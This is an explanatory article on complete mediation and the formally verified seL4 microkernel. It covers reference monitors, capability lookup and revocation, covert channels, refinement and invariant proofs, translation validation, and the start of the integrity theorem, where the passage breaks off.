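# Formally verified kernels and noninterference proofs as evidence that mediation can be complete

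## What is complete mediation, and why would it need a proof?

Complete mediation is the rule that a secure computer system must check every access to every protected object against a policy, with no path around the check. An object may be a file, a region of memory, a device or another program. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the rule in 1975 as one of eight design principles for computers that many people share, and they regarded it as the main support of a protection system. Showing that a real system obeys the rule is hard because a single forgotten path breaks it. The strongest evidence that software can obey it comes from seL4, a small operating-system core for which researchers have published machine-checked mathematical proofs.

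Saltzer and Schroeder meant "every" to include start-up, recovery after a crash, shutdown and maintenance. The rule also depends on a reliable way to tell who is making each request, since a check on the wrong name protects nothing. And it casts doubt on the common shortcut of checking once and remembering the answer. If a file's owner withdraws a program's permission after the program has opened the file, a system that keeps using the remembered answer lets the program keep reading without a valid check.

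### The reference monitor

Three years earlier, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) had described the component that would do the checking. The US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one machine. The study's expert panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write and run any program. Physical barriers do nothing against such a person, so the defence has to control what each running program can access.

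Anderson called the idea a reference monitor. Users and programs that act are subjects, and the things they act on are objects. One can draw the policy as a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object, where each cell lists the rights, such as read or write, that the subject has over the object. The monitor compares every attempted access with the table. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that does this:

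- It must be tamperproof. If a program can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worthless.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs run with the check suspended, those programs are part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two requirements as well.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

"Always invoked" means the same thing as complete mediation. Anderson illustrated its failure with GCOS III, a commercial system of the day. A processor register confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, acting as a simple reference monitor. But a program that needed input or output had to call the GCOS supervisor, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check turned off. If the supervisor itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor and its supporting software came to between 200,000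 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and attackers had already broken into it in several exercises.

Anderson listed the concept's limits. It depends on the system having identified its users correctly, on adequate physical security and on working hardware.

### Kernels, and how much code one has to trust

On a modern computer, the operating system, which controls the machine's resources, does most of the reference monitor's job. Processors have at least two modes. Applications run in user mode, where the processor blocks instructions that would give them direct control of the hardware. The kernel is the part of the operating system that runs in privileged mode, also called kernel mode, where those instructions are allowed.

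The kernel fills in tables of what memory each program may read and write, and a circuit called the memory management unit checks every memory access against them. For most other things, such as sending a message to another program, an application has to call the kernel. Mediation therefore fails if the kernel fills in the tables incorrectly or mishandles a call, or if an application changes the tables itself.

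No higher layer can contain a fault in privileged code, so security engineers pay attention to the size of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the policy to hold. In a monolithic design such as Linux, file storage, networking and device drivers all run inside the kernel. A flaw in a graphics driver can then expose the entire machine, even on a network server that hardly needs graphics. Heiser (2020), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, puts the Linux kernel at about 20 million lines of source code.

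A microkernel keeps in privileged mode only the functions that cannot run anywhere else, chiefly memory protection, switching between programs and passing messages. Drivers and file systems run as ordinary user-mode programs, which the kernel isolates from one another. The seL4 microkernel has ten to twelve thousand lines of code, according to Heiser (2026). Heiser's group, which built seL4, studied known critical Linux compromises and estimated that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29% of them and made another 55% less than critical.

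Mediation can still be incomplete in a small kernel. By Heiser's rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, a kernel of ten thousand lines would contain ten to thirty bugs, and one in the wrong place opens a path around the check. Commercial systems built on microkernels, including QNX and INTEGRITY, have had critical vulnerabilities. But small size does make it possible to examine everything. Heiser estimates that the effort of a correctness proof grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work.

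### Why testing cannot settle the matter

One way to look for holes in a system is to attack it. In the early 1970s, "tiger teams" of experts tried to break into computer systems, and Anderson remarked that no known team had yet failed. He also pointed out that if a team found no way in, the system's security would still be unknown.

The difficulty lies in the form of the claim. Klein, in *Operating System Verification*, writes an access requirement as a formula:

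∀U ∈ users. ∀R ∈ resources. (U, R) ∈ access → (U, R) ∈ policy

Complete mediation means that, for every user U and every resource R, U has access to R only if the policy allows it. One counterexample refutes this claim, but successful tests prove it only if they cover every case. A kernel call that takes a single 64-bit number has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. A machine that tried a billion of them each second would need more than 580 years, and each result could still depend on what the kernel had done beforehand. Everyday use can also leave a forbidden path unnoticed, because people doing their normal work rarely try to read what they aren't allowed to read.

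A proof covers all the cases by reasoning about them in general. A common method uses an invariant, a property that holds before and after every kernel operation. Let I(s) mean that the invariant holds in state s. One first proves I(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. One then proves that for every state s and every event e, if I(s) holds, then I(s′) holds for every state s′ the kernel can reach from s by handling e. By induction, the invariant holds after any sequence of events. If one can also show that the kernel permits only authorised accesses in every state where the invariant holds, then no sequence of calls leads to a forbidden access. Within the model, this is true for any attacker, because the proof assumes nothing about which calls the attacker will choose.

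Such proofs are long, repetitive and detailed, and people make mistakes when they check them by hand. A proof assistant is a program that checks each step mechanically. The main seL4 proofs use Isabelle/HOL, which combines the proof assistant Isabelle with higher-order logic, a formal language rich enough to describe a whole kernel. A person guides the proof, while the software fills in smaller steps and rejects any step that does not follow.

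Klein explains why bugs in the proof assistant are a small worry for Isabelle. Only a small core of the program can create theorems, by applying the basic rules of the logic, and the rest of the program has to go through that core. A bug outside the core therefore cannot turn a false statement into a theorem, though it may prevent a user from proving a true one.

Risk also remains because the theorem is about a mathematical model of the code and a mathematical statement of the policy, and either can be inaccurate. If the compiler interprets C differently from the model, the machine can misbehave even though the theorem is true. A small slip can also make the policy statement wrong. For example, "every lock has a key that opens it" and "one key opens every lock" differ only in the order of "every" and "some" when written as formulas. Verification can establish that the program meets its specification,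 which Klein calls building the program right, but not that the specification describes the right program.

### Leaks that are not accesses

Even if every access is checked, information can escape from a program without any access that the policy forbids. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to a service program owned by somebody else. The customer needs the program to do its work but must stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem.

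The service might leak the data by writing it into its owner's directory or sending the owner a message, and a reference monitor can block both. Other routes are harder to see. If the system prevents one program from writing a file while another is reading it, the service can hold a file open to signal a 1 and close it to signal a 0. A program belonging to the owner tries to open the same file and learns the bit from whether the attempt succeeds. The programs use two more files to synchronize. Both programs have permission to use every file involved. The service can also signal by varying how heavily it loads the disk, which the owner's program can detect from changes in the speed of the rest of the machine.

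Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, gives the standard US government definitions of the two kinds of leak. In a storage channel, such as the file lock, one process directly or indirectly writes a storage location and another directly or indirectly reads it. In a timing channel, one process varies its use of a resource, such as processor time, so that another sees a change in response time, as with the variation in disk load. Gligor adds that the two do not differ fundamentally in theory, and that a storage channel becomes a timing channel if the programs synchronize using a clock instead of a shared variable.

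The distinction still matters a great deal for proofs. A formal model of a kernel describes stored state and may contain no clock. If it has no clock, no theorem about the model can rule out a leak through timing. One also can't simply list the leaks and close them. Lampson thought it unlikely that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

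A system can leak information even when a proof about it is correct, as Millen recounts in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*. Millen had just proved that an experimental kernel satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model, a formal policy meant to keep classified data from people not cleared to see it. The kernel's designer then explained in a meeting that a high-clearance process could signal to a low-clearance one by using up the disk quota, which the low-clearance process could detect. An access-control model covers only what its designers count as an object, and a disk quota is easy to leave out. A claim of complete mediation therefore covers only the objects and channels that were considered in making it.

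### The first attempts at a verified kernel

Researchers took up the challenge almost at once, starting the Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) in 1973 as a joint design of hardware and software in 17 layers. It controlled access throughout with capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that name an object and the rights over it. The team wrote formal specifications for the design but only a few simple proofs as illustrations. Klein notes that it is unclear how much of the system was ever built.

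UCLA Secure Unix got closer to working code. Its team wrote a kernel in simplified Pascal and set out to link the code to a top-level access-control model through two intermediate specifications. They completed about 90% of the specifications and about 20% of the code proofs. The specification work was worthwhile because it exposed significant security errors, but the team found the code proofs painful and tedious. The finished system was in some cases ten times slower than standard Unix, which the team blamed on its compiler and the overhead of switching between programs, not the verification.

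William Bevier's KIT, a "kernel for isolated tasks" from 1987, was the first kernel to have a complete proof. Bevier used a mechanical theorem prover to show that the kernel's assembly code correctly kept a fixed set of tasks apart while letting them exchange one-word messages. The kernel was 620 lines of source code for an invented but realistic processor. It had no shared memory and could not create new tasks while running. The proof resolved the doubt that low-level code might be too intricate to verify formally, but it left open whether the method would scale to a general-purpose kernel.

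By Klein's account, more than a decade passed before anyone made another serious attempt on a larger scale. In 2009 the seL4 team completed a machine-checked proof, on a scale KIT had lacked, that about 8,500 lines of C code behave as their specification describes. But a kernel can match its specification and still let a program bypass the policy if the specification itself allows it. Do the later proofs show that mediation can be complete, and if so, over what: the memory of one machine, everything the kernel stores, the timing of its responses, or the whole system built on it?

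## How does seL4 decide whether an access is allowed?

A program running on seL4 can use its own memory freely, but for almost anything else it has to call the kernel and name a capability. The kernel carries out the request if the program holds a capability of the right type with sufficient rights, and otherwise refuses it. The *seL4 Reference Manual* (Grosvenor and Walker, 2026) lists one exception: a program needs no capability to give up the rest of its turn on the processor.

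Each capability refers to a kernel object, and Heiser counts ten types of these objects. One type holds the state of a thread, a single running sequence of instructions. Others represent pages of memory, the tables that map those pages, and channels for messages. The capabilities that a thread can use make up its capability space. Each capability space corresponds to one row of Anderson's policy table, and the kernel has no separate master table.

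### From an address to an operation

Programs refer to capabilities by address, and a capability address is simply an integer. To suspend another thread, for example, a program passes the kernel the address of a capability to that thread. The kernel then proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the root of the caller's capability space. The space consists of tables called CNodes, whose slots each hold one capability or nothing.
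2. It compares the leading bits of the address with a short pattern, called a guard, that belongs to the root table. If they differ, the lookup fails.
3. It uses the next bits as a slot number, taking *k* bits if the table has 2ᵏ slots.
4. If the slot holds a capability to another CNode and some of the address remains, it repeats steps 2 and 3 in that table. Otherwise the lookup ends at this slot.
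5. It checks that the slot holds a capability, that the capability's type supports the operation and that its rights are sufficient. It then performs the operation or rejects it.

Grosvenor and Walker work through the 32-bit address 0x00F06000, in which each digit after the "0x" stands for four bits. The root table has 256 slots and a four-bit guard of 0. The first digit matches the guard, and the next two select slot 0F, which leads to a second table with the same guard and number of slots. The next digit, 0, matches that table's guard, and 60 selects the slot that holds the capability. The last two digits are unused because there is no further table to search.

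The meaning of a right depends on the type of object. For an endpoint, which carries messages between threads, Read allows receiving, Write allows sending, and Grant allows the sender to attach capabilities to a message. For a page of memory, Read and Write determine whether the holder can map it as readable or writable. Thread capabilities are not divided by rights, so anyone who holds one can stop the thread or change its registers.

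Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) write in *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* that a program can make up an address but not a capability. A made-up address is harmless because the kernel interprets it inside the caller's own capability space, where it leads either to a capability the caller already has or to an error. To forge a capability, a program would have to write into a CNode, and CNodes occupy memory that no program can map. Programs can only ask the kernel to copy, move or delete capabilities, and each such request requires a capability to the CNode.

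### Where kernel objects come from

This protection would fail if the same region of memory could be a CNode and a writable page at once, because a program could then write itself a capability to anything. seL4 prevents this through the way it allocates memory. Free memory consists of objects called Untyped. A program that holds a capability to an Untyped object can ask the kernel to retype part of it, turning that part into objects of another type.

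The kernel keeps a watermark for each Untyped region that marks how much of it is used. It places new objects at the watermark, then moves the watermark past them, so new objects never overlap old ones. The caller receives a capability with full rights to each new object. The caller can also split a region into smaller Untyped regions and give one to another program as a memory allowance. The kernel reuses a region from the beginning only when no capabilities to the objects in it remain, and it clears the memory first so the next user finds no leftover data.

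Most kernels take memory for their own records from a shared pool called a heap, but seL4 has no heap. At start-up it reserves a fixed amount of memory for its code, data and stack, and gives away the rest as Untyped capabilities. A program that wants a new thread has to supply the memory in which the kernel will record that thread's state. As Heiser points out, the kernel therefore cannot run out of memory, and one program cannot deprive another of memory by making the kernel use up a shared pool. A shared pool would also allow the kind of leak that Millen encountered with the disk quota.

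The design makes programming harder. Reusch, Hille and colleagues (2026), in *Microkernel Construction*, note that applications have to estimate how many capability slots they will need and install each level of their page tables themselves. Memory also becomes more fragmented.

### Passing authority on and taking it back

The holder of a capability can usually copy it, or "mint" a version with fewer rights. If a program asks for rights that the source capability lacks, the kernel silently drops them. A program can pass a capability to another program in a message only if its endpoint capability includes the Grant right. Otherwise, the kernel delivers the message's data without the capabilities.

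Minting can also attach a number, called a badge, to an endpoint capability. The kernel delivers the badge with each message sent through that capability, and the holder cannot change it. The server can therefore reliably tell who is making each request, as complete mediation requires. A file server, for instance, can give each client a capability with a different badge. Because the kernel does not implement files, it checks only whether a client may contact the server, and the server must decide which files that client may read.

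The kernel keeps a derivation tree that records where each capability came from. Revoking a capability deletes everything derived from it, in every capability space, but leaves the capability itself in place. Suppose program A derives a capability for program B, and B gives a copy to program C. The kernel normally places C's copy beside B's in the tree, not beneath it, so A can revoke both but B cannot revoke C's. Revoking the capability to an Untyped region removes all the objects made from that region, so the region's owner can shut down an entire subsystem with one call.

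That call may take a while. Reusch and colleagues describe how the kernel deletes the derived capabilities one at a time, pausing if a hardware interrupt arrives and resuming later. Another program may run in the meantime and use a capability that the kernel has not yet deleted. Grosvenor and Walker add that a revocation stops partway and does not resume if it destroys the thread that requested it or deletes the storage that holds the capability being revoked. They advise programmers to arrange their systems so that neither can happen.

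### Does a remembered check count?

A processor can make billions of memory accesses a second, too many for the kernel to check each one. The kernel checks earlier, when a program asks to map a page. The program presents capabilities for the page and for the address space where the page should appear. If these are valid, the kernel writes a page table entry giving the page's location and the permitted kinds of access.

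From then on, the memory management unit checks each load and store against the entry. If there is no entry, or the entry forbids the access, the processor stops the instruction and enters the kernel, which reports the fault to a handler. The processor keeps copies of recently used entries in a small, fast cache called the translation lookaside buffer (TLB) to avoid rereading the tables.

So seL4 remembers the result of an authority check, in two places. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of such shortcuts, but they did not forbid them. They required the system to update remembered results whenever authority changes. For a page of memory, revocation therefore has to undo three things:

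- the capability, so that the program cannot map the page again;
- the page-table entry that the program created with it;
- any copy of that entry in the TLB, which would otherwise let the program keep using the page.

seL4 ties each mapping to the page capability that created it, so when it deletes the capability it can find and clear the entry. The TLB step is easy to get wrong, and Murray and colleagues assumed in their proof that the kernel performs its TLB operations in the right places. It also matters which capability one revokes. Revoking a page table removes the mappings but leaves the program its capabilities to the pages, and it can use them to map the pages somewhere else. And no revocation can take back data that a program has already copied.

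seL4 leaves memory checks to hardware, so it would fail, like any other system that does so, if complete mediation required software to make a fresh decision at every access. A more sensible requirement is that a tamperproof mechanism compares every access with the policy currently in force. Anderson counted the memory register in GCOS III as a simple reference monitor, and on that view the memory management unit is part of the monitor too. seL4 then meets the requirement for memory if the hardware checks every access correctly, only the kernel can change the page tables, and revocation clears every cached result. This reasoning covers accesses by the processor, but devices that reach memory directly can bypass the memory management unit.

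When a thread sends a capability in a message, it may have to wait for a receiver, and it could lose the capability while it waits. The kernel therefore looks the capability up again at the moment of transfer. However, it checks the right to send only before the thread joins the queue, and revoking the thread's endpoint capability does not remove it from the queue. To cut off a client, a server must also cancel the client's waiting messages with a separate operation, or one may still arrive after the revocation.

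When a thread calls a server and waits for an answer, the standard version of the kernel gives the server a single-use capability to reply. This capability remains valid even if somebody destroys the endpoint used for the call. The risk is limited because the server can only use it to answer a thread that is still waiting for a reply.

### Two partitions, one direction

Murray and colleagues give a small example of both kinds of checking together. It has two partitions, each a group of programs and kernel objects that the policy treats as a unit. Information may flow from Partition 1 to Partition 2 but not back. The partitions share a page of memory, which Partition 1 can read and write and Partition 2 can only read. Partition 1 can also alert Partition 2 through a notification, which the developers called an asynchronous endpoint in 2013. A notification holds a single word of flags. A signal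 sets flags, and a successful wait returns the flags and clears them.

| Object | Partition 1 may | Partition 2 may | What checks the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared page | Read and write | Read | Memory management unit, at each access; kernel, when mapping the page |
| Notification | Signal | Wait or poll | Kernel, at each call |
| Own private memory | Read and write | Read and write | Memory management unit, at each access; kernel, when mapping the pages |
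| Own threads, tables and other kernel objects | Whatever its capabilities allow | Whatever its capabilities allow | Kernel, at each call |
| Everything else in the other partition | Nothing | Nothing | Memory management unit finds no mapping; kernel finds no capability |

Suppose a malicious program in Partition 2 tries to send data back to Partition 1. If it writes to the shared page, the memory management unit blocks the store because the mapping is read-only. The program cannot get a writable mapping from the kernel, because its partition has at most a capability with the Read right, and minting cannot add Write. It also cannot get a stronger capability from a colluding program in Partition 1, because no channel between the partitions carries capabilities.

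Partition 1 needs a signal-only capability to the notification. If it could also wait on the notification, it could look at the flags and find out whether Partition 2 had collected the last signal. Partition 2 could then send information back by choosing when to collect. Signalling also never makes the sender wait. An ordinary endpoint would be unsuitable because its sender normally waits until a receiver takes the message, and so learns something about what the receiver is doing.

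### Who sets the policy?

After starting up, seL4 runs one user-level program, the initial thread. This thread begins with authority over the whole system, including capabilities to all the memory that the kernel has not kept for itself. Every other program gets its authority from the initial thread, directly or through intermediaries. The kernel's code contains no rule that information may flow from Partition 1 to Partition 2.

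To set up the example, the initial thread retypes memory into the threads, tables, pages and notification. It maps the shared page as writable for Partition 1, then derives a read-only capability and uses it to map the page for Partition 2. It puts a signal-only capability to the notification in Partition 1's capability space and a wait-only one in Partition 2's. Finally, it has to destroy itself, because it holds complete authority and could otherwise undo the separation. The information-flow proof by Murray and colleagues applies from that point on.

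The kernel enforces whatever distribution of capabilities the initial thread sets up. If the initial thread mistakenly maps the shared page as writable for Partition 2, every check will work as designed and Partition 2 will be able to write to the page. A proof that the kernel permits only authorised changes cannot reveal this mistake unless somebody has also written down the intended policy and compared it with the capabilities the initial thread handed out.

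If a system needs to create and remove programs while it is running, the initial program can stay on as a resource manager. Heiser describes one that divides free memory among largely independent subsystems and can remove any of them by revoking the capabilities it gave out. Such a manager can change the policy at any time, so it remains in the trusted computing base as long as the system runs.

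## How was the kernel's code proved to match its specification?

Capability lookup, retyping and revocation protect a system only if the kernel's C code carries them out correctly in every case. Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues proved in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) that the code matches a formal description of the kernel called the abstract specification. This property, functional correctness, means that the code does only what the specification allows, whatever a program asks for and whatever the kernel has done before. The proof assumed that the assembly code, start-up code, hardware and compiler worked correctly. Later work removed the compiler assumption for some processors.

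### Four descriptions of the same kernel

The proof connects descriptions of seL4 at different levels of detail. The abstract specification is the least detailed. For every kernel call, it gives the format of the arguments, the errors the kernel may return and the effect on the system's state, but not how the kernel achieves that effect. If several outcomes are acceptable, it allows them all.

The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. For example, it represents the capability derivation tree as a doubly linked list, while the abstract specification represents it simply as a tree.

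The kernel's developers wrote a prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language, and a tool translated it into Isabelle's logic to produce the executable specification. The developers could also connect the prototype to a simulated processor and run real programs on it, which let them try out the design while their colleagues reasoned about it. They rewrote the kernel by hand in C for the finished version because Haskell programs need a support system much bigger than seL4 itself. The Haskell program is not part of the proof, so an error in translating it cannot make the theorem about the C code false.

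The team used a parser to convert the C code into a model in Isabelle. The model represents memory as a function from addresses to bytes, which lets the team reason about the pointer tricks kernels rely on. To keep the proof manageable, the programmers gave up a few features of C, such as function calls through pointers and taking the address of a local variable.

The choice of which thread to run next shows how the levels differ:

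| Level | Size | How it chooses the next thread |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | Any runnable thread, or the idle thread |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines of Isabelle, from 5,700 lines of Haskell | Searches the queues from the highest priority down and takes the first runnable thread |
| C code | 8,700 lines of C | The same search, using arrays and pointers |
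| Machine code | About 11,700 instructions in a 2013 version | The same search, using registers and memory addresses |

### What refinement means

The relation between one level and the next is refinement. Let C(s, e) be the set of states that the code can reach from a starting state s after a sequence of events e, such as kernel calls and interrupts. Let A(s, e) be the set that the abstract specification allows. Counting only the parts of the state that user programs can see, the code refines the specification if:

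∀s. ∀e. C(s, e) ⊆ A(s, e)

The code may do less than the specification allows, but never more. For instance, the specification allows the kernel to run any runnable thread, so the code can always run the one with the highest priority. A kernel that froze on every call would satisfy this condition, because its set of outcomes would be empty and the empty set is a subset of every set. The team separately proved that every kernel call finishes and that the code never fails.

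Like the proof of an invariant, the proof of refinement goes one step at a time. It uses a relation R that links each state of the specification, σ, to the states of the code, s, that represent it. For each step one has to prove:

R(σ, s) and the code can go from s to s′ ⟹ there is a σ′ such that the specification can go from σ to σ′, and R(σ′, s′)

If the two levels start in related states, they remain related after one event, and by induction after any number. The team used this method, called forward simulation, to prove that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one. The C code therefore refines the abstract specification.

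The model also has to include the programs that run on the kernel. It allows them to change any memory they can access in any way, so the theorem holds even for malicious programs.

### A small example: changing a thread's priority

Suppose a program asks the kernel to change a thread's priority from 5 to 9. The kernel has a queue of waiting threads for each priority. Most seL4 calls have a checking phase, which validates the arguments and confirms the caller's authority without changing anything, followed by an execution phase that must not fail. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, print the C function that does the work in the execution phase. It has three steps:

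1. If the thread is in a queue, remove it from the queue for its old priority.
2. If the thread was in a queue and is still runnable, add it to the queue for its new priority. If it is no longer runnable, mark it as not queued.
3. Record the new priority.

The function is less than twenty lines long, but showing that it matches the executable specification requires several facts:

- The pointer that the function receives leads to a real thread object.
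- The number 9 is a valid position in the array of queues. Otherwise the code could write past the end of the array and damage other kernel data.
- If the thread's record marks it as queued, it really is in queue 5.
- Both queues are still properly linked afterwards, and nothing else has changed.

If the code had done step 3 first and then looked up the thread's priority to find its old queue, it would have tried to remove the thread from queue 9. The proof would fail there because the two levels would no longer be in related states.

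The refinement proof would also fail if a programmer had left the capability check out of the C code, because a caller without the right capability could then change the priority, whereas the executable specification would return an error. Refinement therefore guarantees that the code contains every check the specification requires, and that no unusual input bypasses those checks.

### Why invariants took most of the work

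The function is correct only if the queues are well-formed when it starts. The team had to prove this as an invariant, which meant showing that every kernel operation preserves it, including those unrelated to scheduling. A stray write while the kernel was deleting a page table could corrupt a queue as easily as a mistake in the scheduler.

The team proved more than 150 invariants. They took about 80% of the effort of connecting the two specifications, while the step-by-step comparison took only about 20%. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues divide the invariants into four groups:

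- Memory invariants state, for example, that kernel objects do not overlap.
- Typing invariants state that each reference the kernel may use leads to an object of the expected type.
- Data-structure invariants state that lists are properly linked and end where they should.
- Algorithmic invariants describe how seL4 in particular works. One states that if a capability to reply to a thread exists, that thread is waiting for a reply.

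The algorithmic invariants were the hardest to prove. Many of them are needed to show that the kernel can safely delete objects and reuse their memory. The kernel can safely reuse an Untyped region only if nothing still refers to the old objects there. Otherwise, a program could get a writable page that overlaps a CNode.

Searching all of memory for such references would be slow. The kernel only checks whether the region's Untyped capability has any children in the derivation tree, which takes a quick comparison of pointers. Klein, Andronick and colleagues outline why this is enough:

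1. If an object contains references to other objects, a capability to it exists somewhere.
2. Any capability to an object inside an Untyped region descends from the capability to that region. The same is true of capabilities to smaller Untyped regions inside it.
3. So if the region's capability has no children, there are no capabilities to objects in the region, and none of those objects refers to anything else.
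4. References in seL4 work in both directions: if object x refers to object y, one can also get from y back to x, directly or through other objects. Since the old objects refer to nothing, nothing refers to them.

Each step in this argument is an invariant or follows from one, and the whole kernel has to preserve those invariants. Small changes to the design can therefore require a lot of work on the proof. When the developers added reply capabilities, they changed less than 5% of the code, but repairing the proof took about a year of one person's work.

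The developers also designed the kernel to make invariants easier to preserve. It keeps interrupts switched off except at a few chosen points, so other code rarely runs while a data structure is half updated. The verified version runs on only one processor core, which avoids the much harder problem of two cores changing the same data at once.

### Size and effort

In 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof covered about 7,500 of the C lines, leaving out the code that starts the machine. Other sources give slightly different totals, partly because the kernel has continued to change. The proof script was 200,000 lines long, including libraries and tool-generated proofs. About 110,000 lines connected the two specifications, and 55,000 connected the C code to the executable specification. Together, these two parts amount to roughly 22 lines of proof for each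 verified line of C.

Published figures for the effort range from 11 to 25 person-years because they measure different things. Klein, Andronick and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown. The highest figure is from *Proof Statistics*, a web page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed seL4.

| Person-years | What the figure includes |
|---|---|
| 11 | The proofs about seL4 itself: 8 to connect the two specifications, including the invariants, and 3 to connect the C code |
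| About 20 | The same 11, plus 9 for reusable tools and libraries and about half a year for the formal specifications |
| About 25 | Design, documentation, implementation and verification together |

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and the proof took 20.5, for a total of 22.7, so the figure of 25 is probably a looser estimate of the same work. A team that already has the tools would need 11 person-years for the proof, while a team starting from nothing in 2005 would have needed about 20. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6, because they had learned how to do it.

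Proving that the two specifications matched led to about 300 changes in the abstract one and 200 in the executable one. About half of these fixed real errors, including missing checks on input from user programs. Verifying the C code then revealed 144 bugs, in addition to 16 already found through testing and use. Most of the 144 were simple mistakes, such as typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many were serious enough to crash the kernel or make it vulnerable. In one case, the interrupt hardware used 0xFF to mean "no interrupt", but one piece of code checked for zero instead.

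### What the proof rules out

An attacker who can corrupt the kernel doesn't need to defeat its capability checks. The checks rely on CNodes and page tables in the kernel's memory, and they will approve a forged capability if it is stored in the right place. Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues (2010), in a shorter account of the proof, list common programming errors that cannot occur in the verified code if the assumptions hold. Several of them would open a path around the checks:

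- **Buffer overflows.** If the kernel wrote past the end of an array, it could overwrite a CNode slot and create a capability that nobody had granted.
- **Bad pointers.** If the kernel followed a null pointer or mistook user data for a kernel object, a program might control what the kernel read or wrote next.
- **Code injection.** If an attacker's instructions ran in privileged mode, they could ignore every check.
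- **Undefined behaviour.** The C standard does not define the result of some operations, such as dividing by zero. A compiler may assume that they never happen and can remove a safety check as a result.

The C model includes an explicit condition at each operation that could cause a null-pointer or arithmetic error, and the team proved that every condition holds. The main theorem rules out code injection, because the specification never allows foreign code to run as part of the kernel and the C code can do only what the specification allows. Unlike a search for known types of bug, the theorem also rules out attacks that nobody has thought of yet, provided that they work by making the C code do something outside its specification.

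For the verified C code, the refinement proof provides the complete analysis that Anderson required of a reference monitor. It also shows that no sequence of kernel calls can corrupt the mechanism.

### From C to machine code

Processors run machine code, so the 2009 result depended on the compiler. GCC, the compiler used for seL4, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, according to Heiser, and probably contains bugs. It may also interpret C differently from the model in Isabelle.

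The team first tried CompCert, a C compiler that has its own correctness proof. When they first compiled the verified kernel with it, the kernel crashed. The fault was in the team's instructions for the linker, the program that assembles the compiled pieces into one file. Those instructions relied on behavior specific to GCC. The crash showed that a verified kernel and a verified compiler can still fail together if the assumptions between them don't match. A deeper mismatch was that seL4 deliberately breaks some rules of the C standard that CompCert's proof requires programs to follow.

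Sewell, Myreen and Klein, in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, took another approach. They left GCC unverified and checked the particular machine code it had produced. This is called translation validation, and it works on one function at a time:

1. A tool called a decompiler turns the machine code into a mathematical function. It works inside HOL4, a proof assistant closely related to Isabelle/HOL, and proves that the function matches a detailed model of ARM processors. Researchers had tested that model extensively against real chips.
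2. Other tools convert this function and the Isabelle model of the C code into the same simple language of steps and branches.
3. The checker asks an SMT solver whether any input could make the two versions disagree. An SMT solver is a program that looks for values that make a formula true, or shows that there are none. The team used two, Z3 and SONOLAR.

For example, GCC compiles a C function that returns (i + j) / 2 for two unsigned numbers into three instructions, which add the numbers, shift the sum right by one bit, and return. The solver must show that the division and the shift give the same result for every pair of 32-bit numbers.

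Loops are harder because they can repeat any number of times. The tool looks for a point in the C loop and a point in the machine-code loop that execution reaches in step. It then proves by induction that the variables correspond each time execution reaches those points. If the compiler has reorganised the loop so much that no such points exist, the method fails.

The earlier proof also helped at this stage. For example, it had shown that the kernel's pointers are valid, so the solver could assume this where the compiler had relied on it.

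With GCC's optimisation set to level 1, the tool verified 234 of 260 functions. It could not handle the other 26, which were 21 routines that control the hardware directly (also left out of the C proof), three start-up functions and two optional fast versions of message passing. At level 2, the kernel's normal setting, it verified only 145 of 225, mainly because GCC had merged hardware instructions into other functions or rearranged loops. By 2014 the count was 214 of 266. Using level 1 instead of level 2 made kernel calls 15–20% slower.

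Sewell and colleagues found no compiler bugs, only small differences between how GCC interprets C and how they did. Their result means that we no longer have to trust the compiler, but we do have to trust a much smaller checking tool and two solvers. This is a large improvement, though weaker than a theorem checked from end to end in Isabelle. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) describes work towards repeating the check with more dependable tools.

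Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists this step as complete for 32-bit ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors. On other processors, the compiler is still part of the trusted computing base.

### Correct code, wrong rules

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues concede that a cynic might say their proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. For example, if the abstract specification had left out the rule that a sender needs the Grant right to pass capabilities in a message, the C code could still have matched the specification and the proof would have succeeded. Any program able to send a message could then have given away its capabilities.

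The specification is easier to review than the code because it uses simpler concepts and is about a third as long when both are written in the same notation. But it still has thousands of lines, and its treatment of access is spread over many operations, so no single line states that programs can reach only what the policy allows. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, developers still test the verified code, partly to check whether the specification describes what they intended.

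A stronger approach is to write down the intended property separately and prove that the specification has it. Refinement then extends many such properties to the code. If every state in A(s, e) satisfies an access rule, every state in C(s, e) does too, because C(s, e) is a subset of A(s, e). Secrecy is harder to extend, since the code could use a secret to make a choice that the specification leaves open. But the team could prove rules about who may change what by working entirely with the specification. That proof took about seven person-months, roughly a tenth of their estimate for a proof directly about the C code.

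## Does the integrity theorem amount to complete mediation?

The integrity theorem very nearly amounts to complete mediation of changes to a system's state. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues proved in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011) that a program running on seL4 can change only what a written policy allows and cannot gain authority beyond that policy. They proved both results about the abstract specification, and refinement extends them to the C code. The theorems do not cover everything a program might learn, and they treat all the programs inside one boundary as a single party.

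### The policy as a graph

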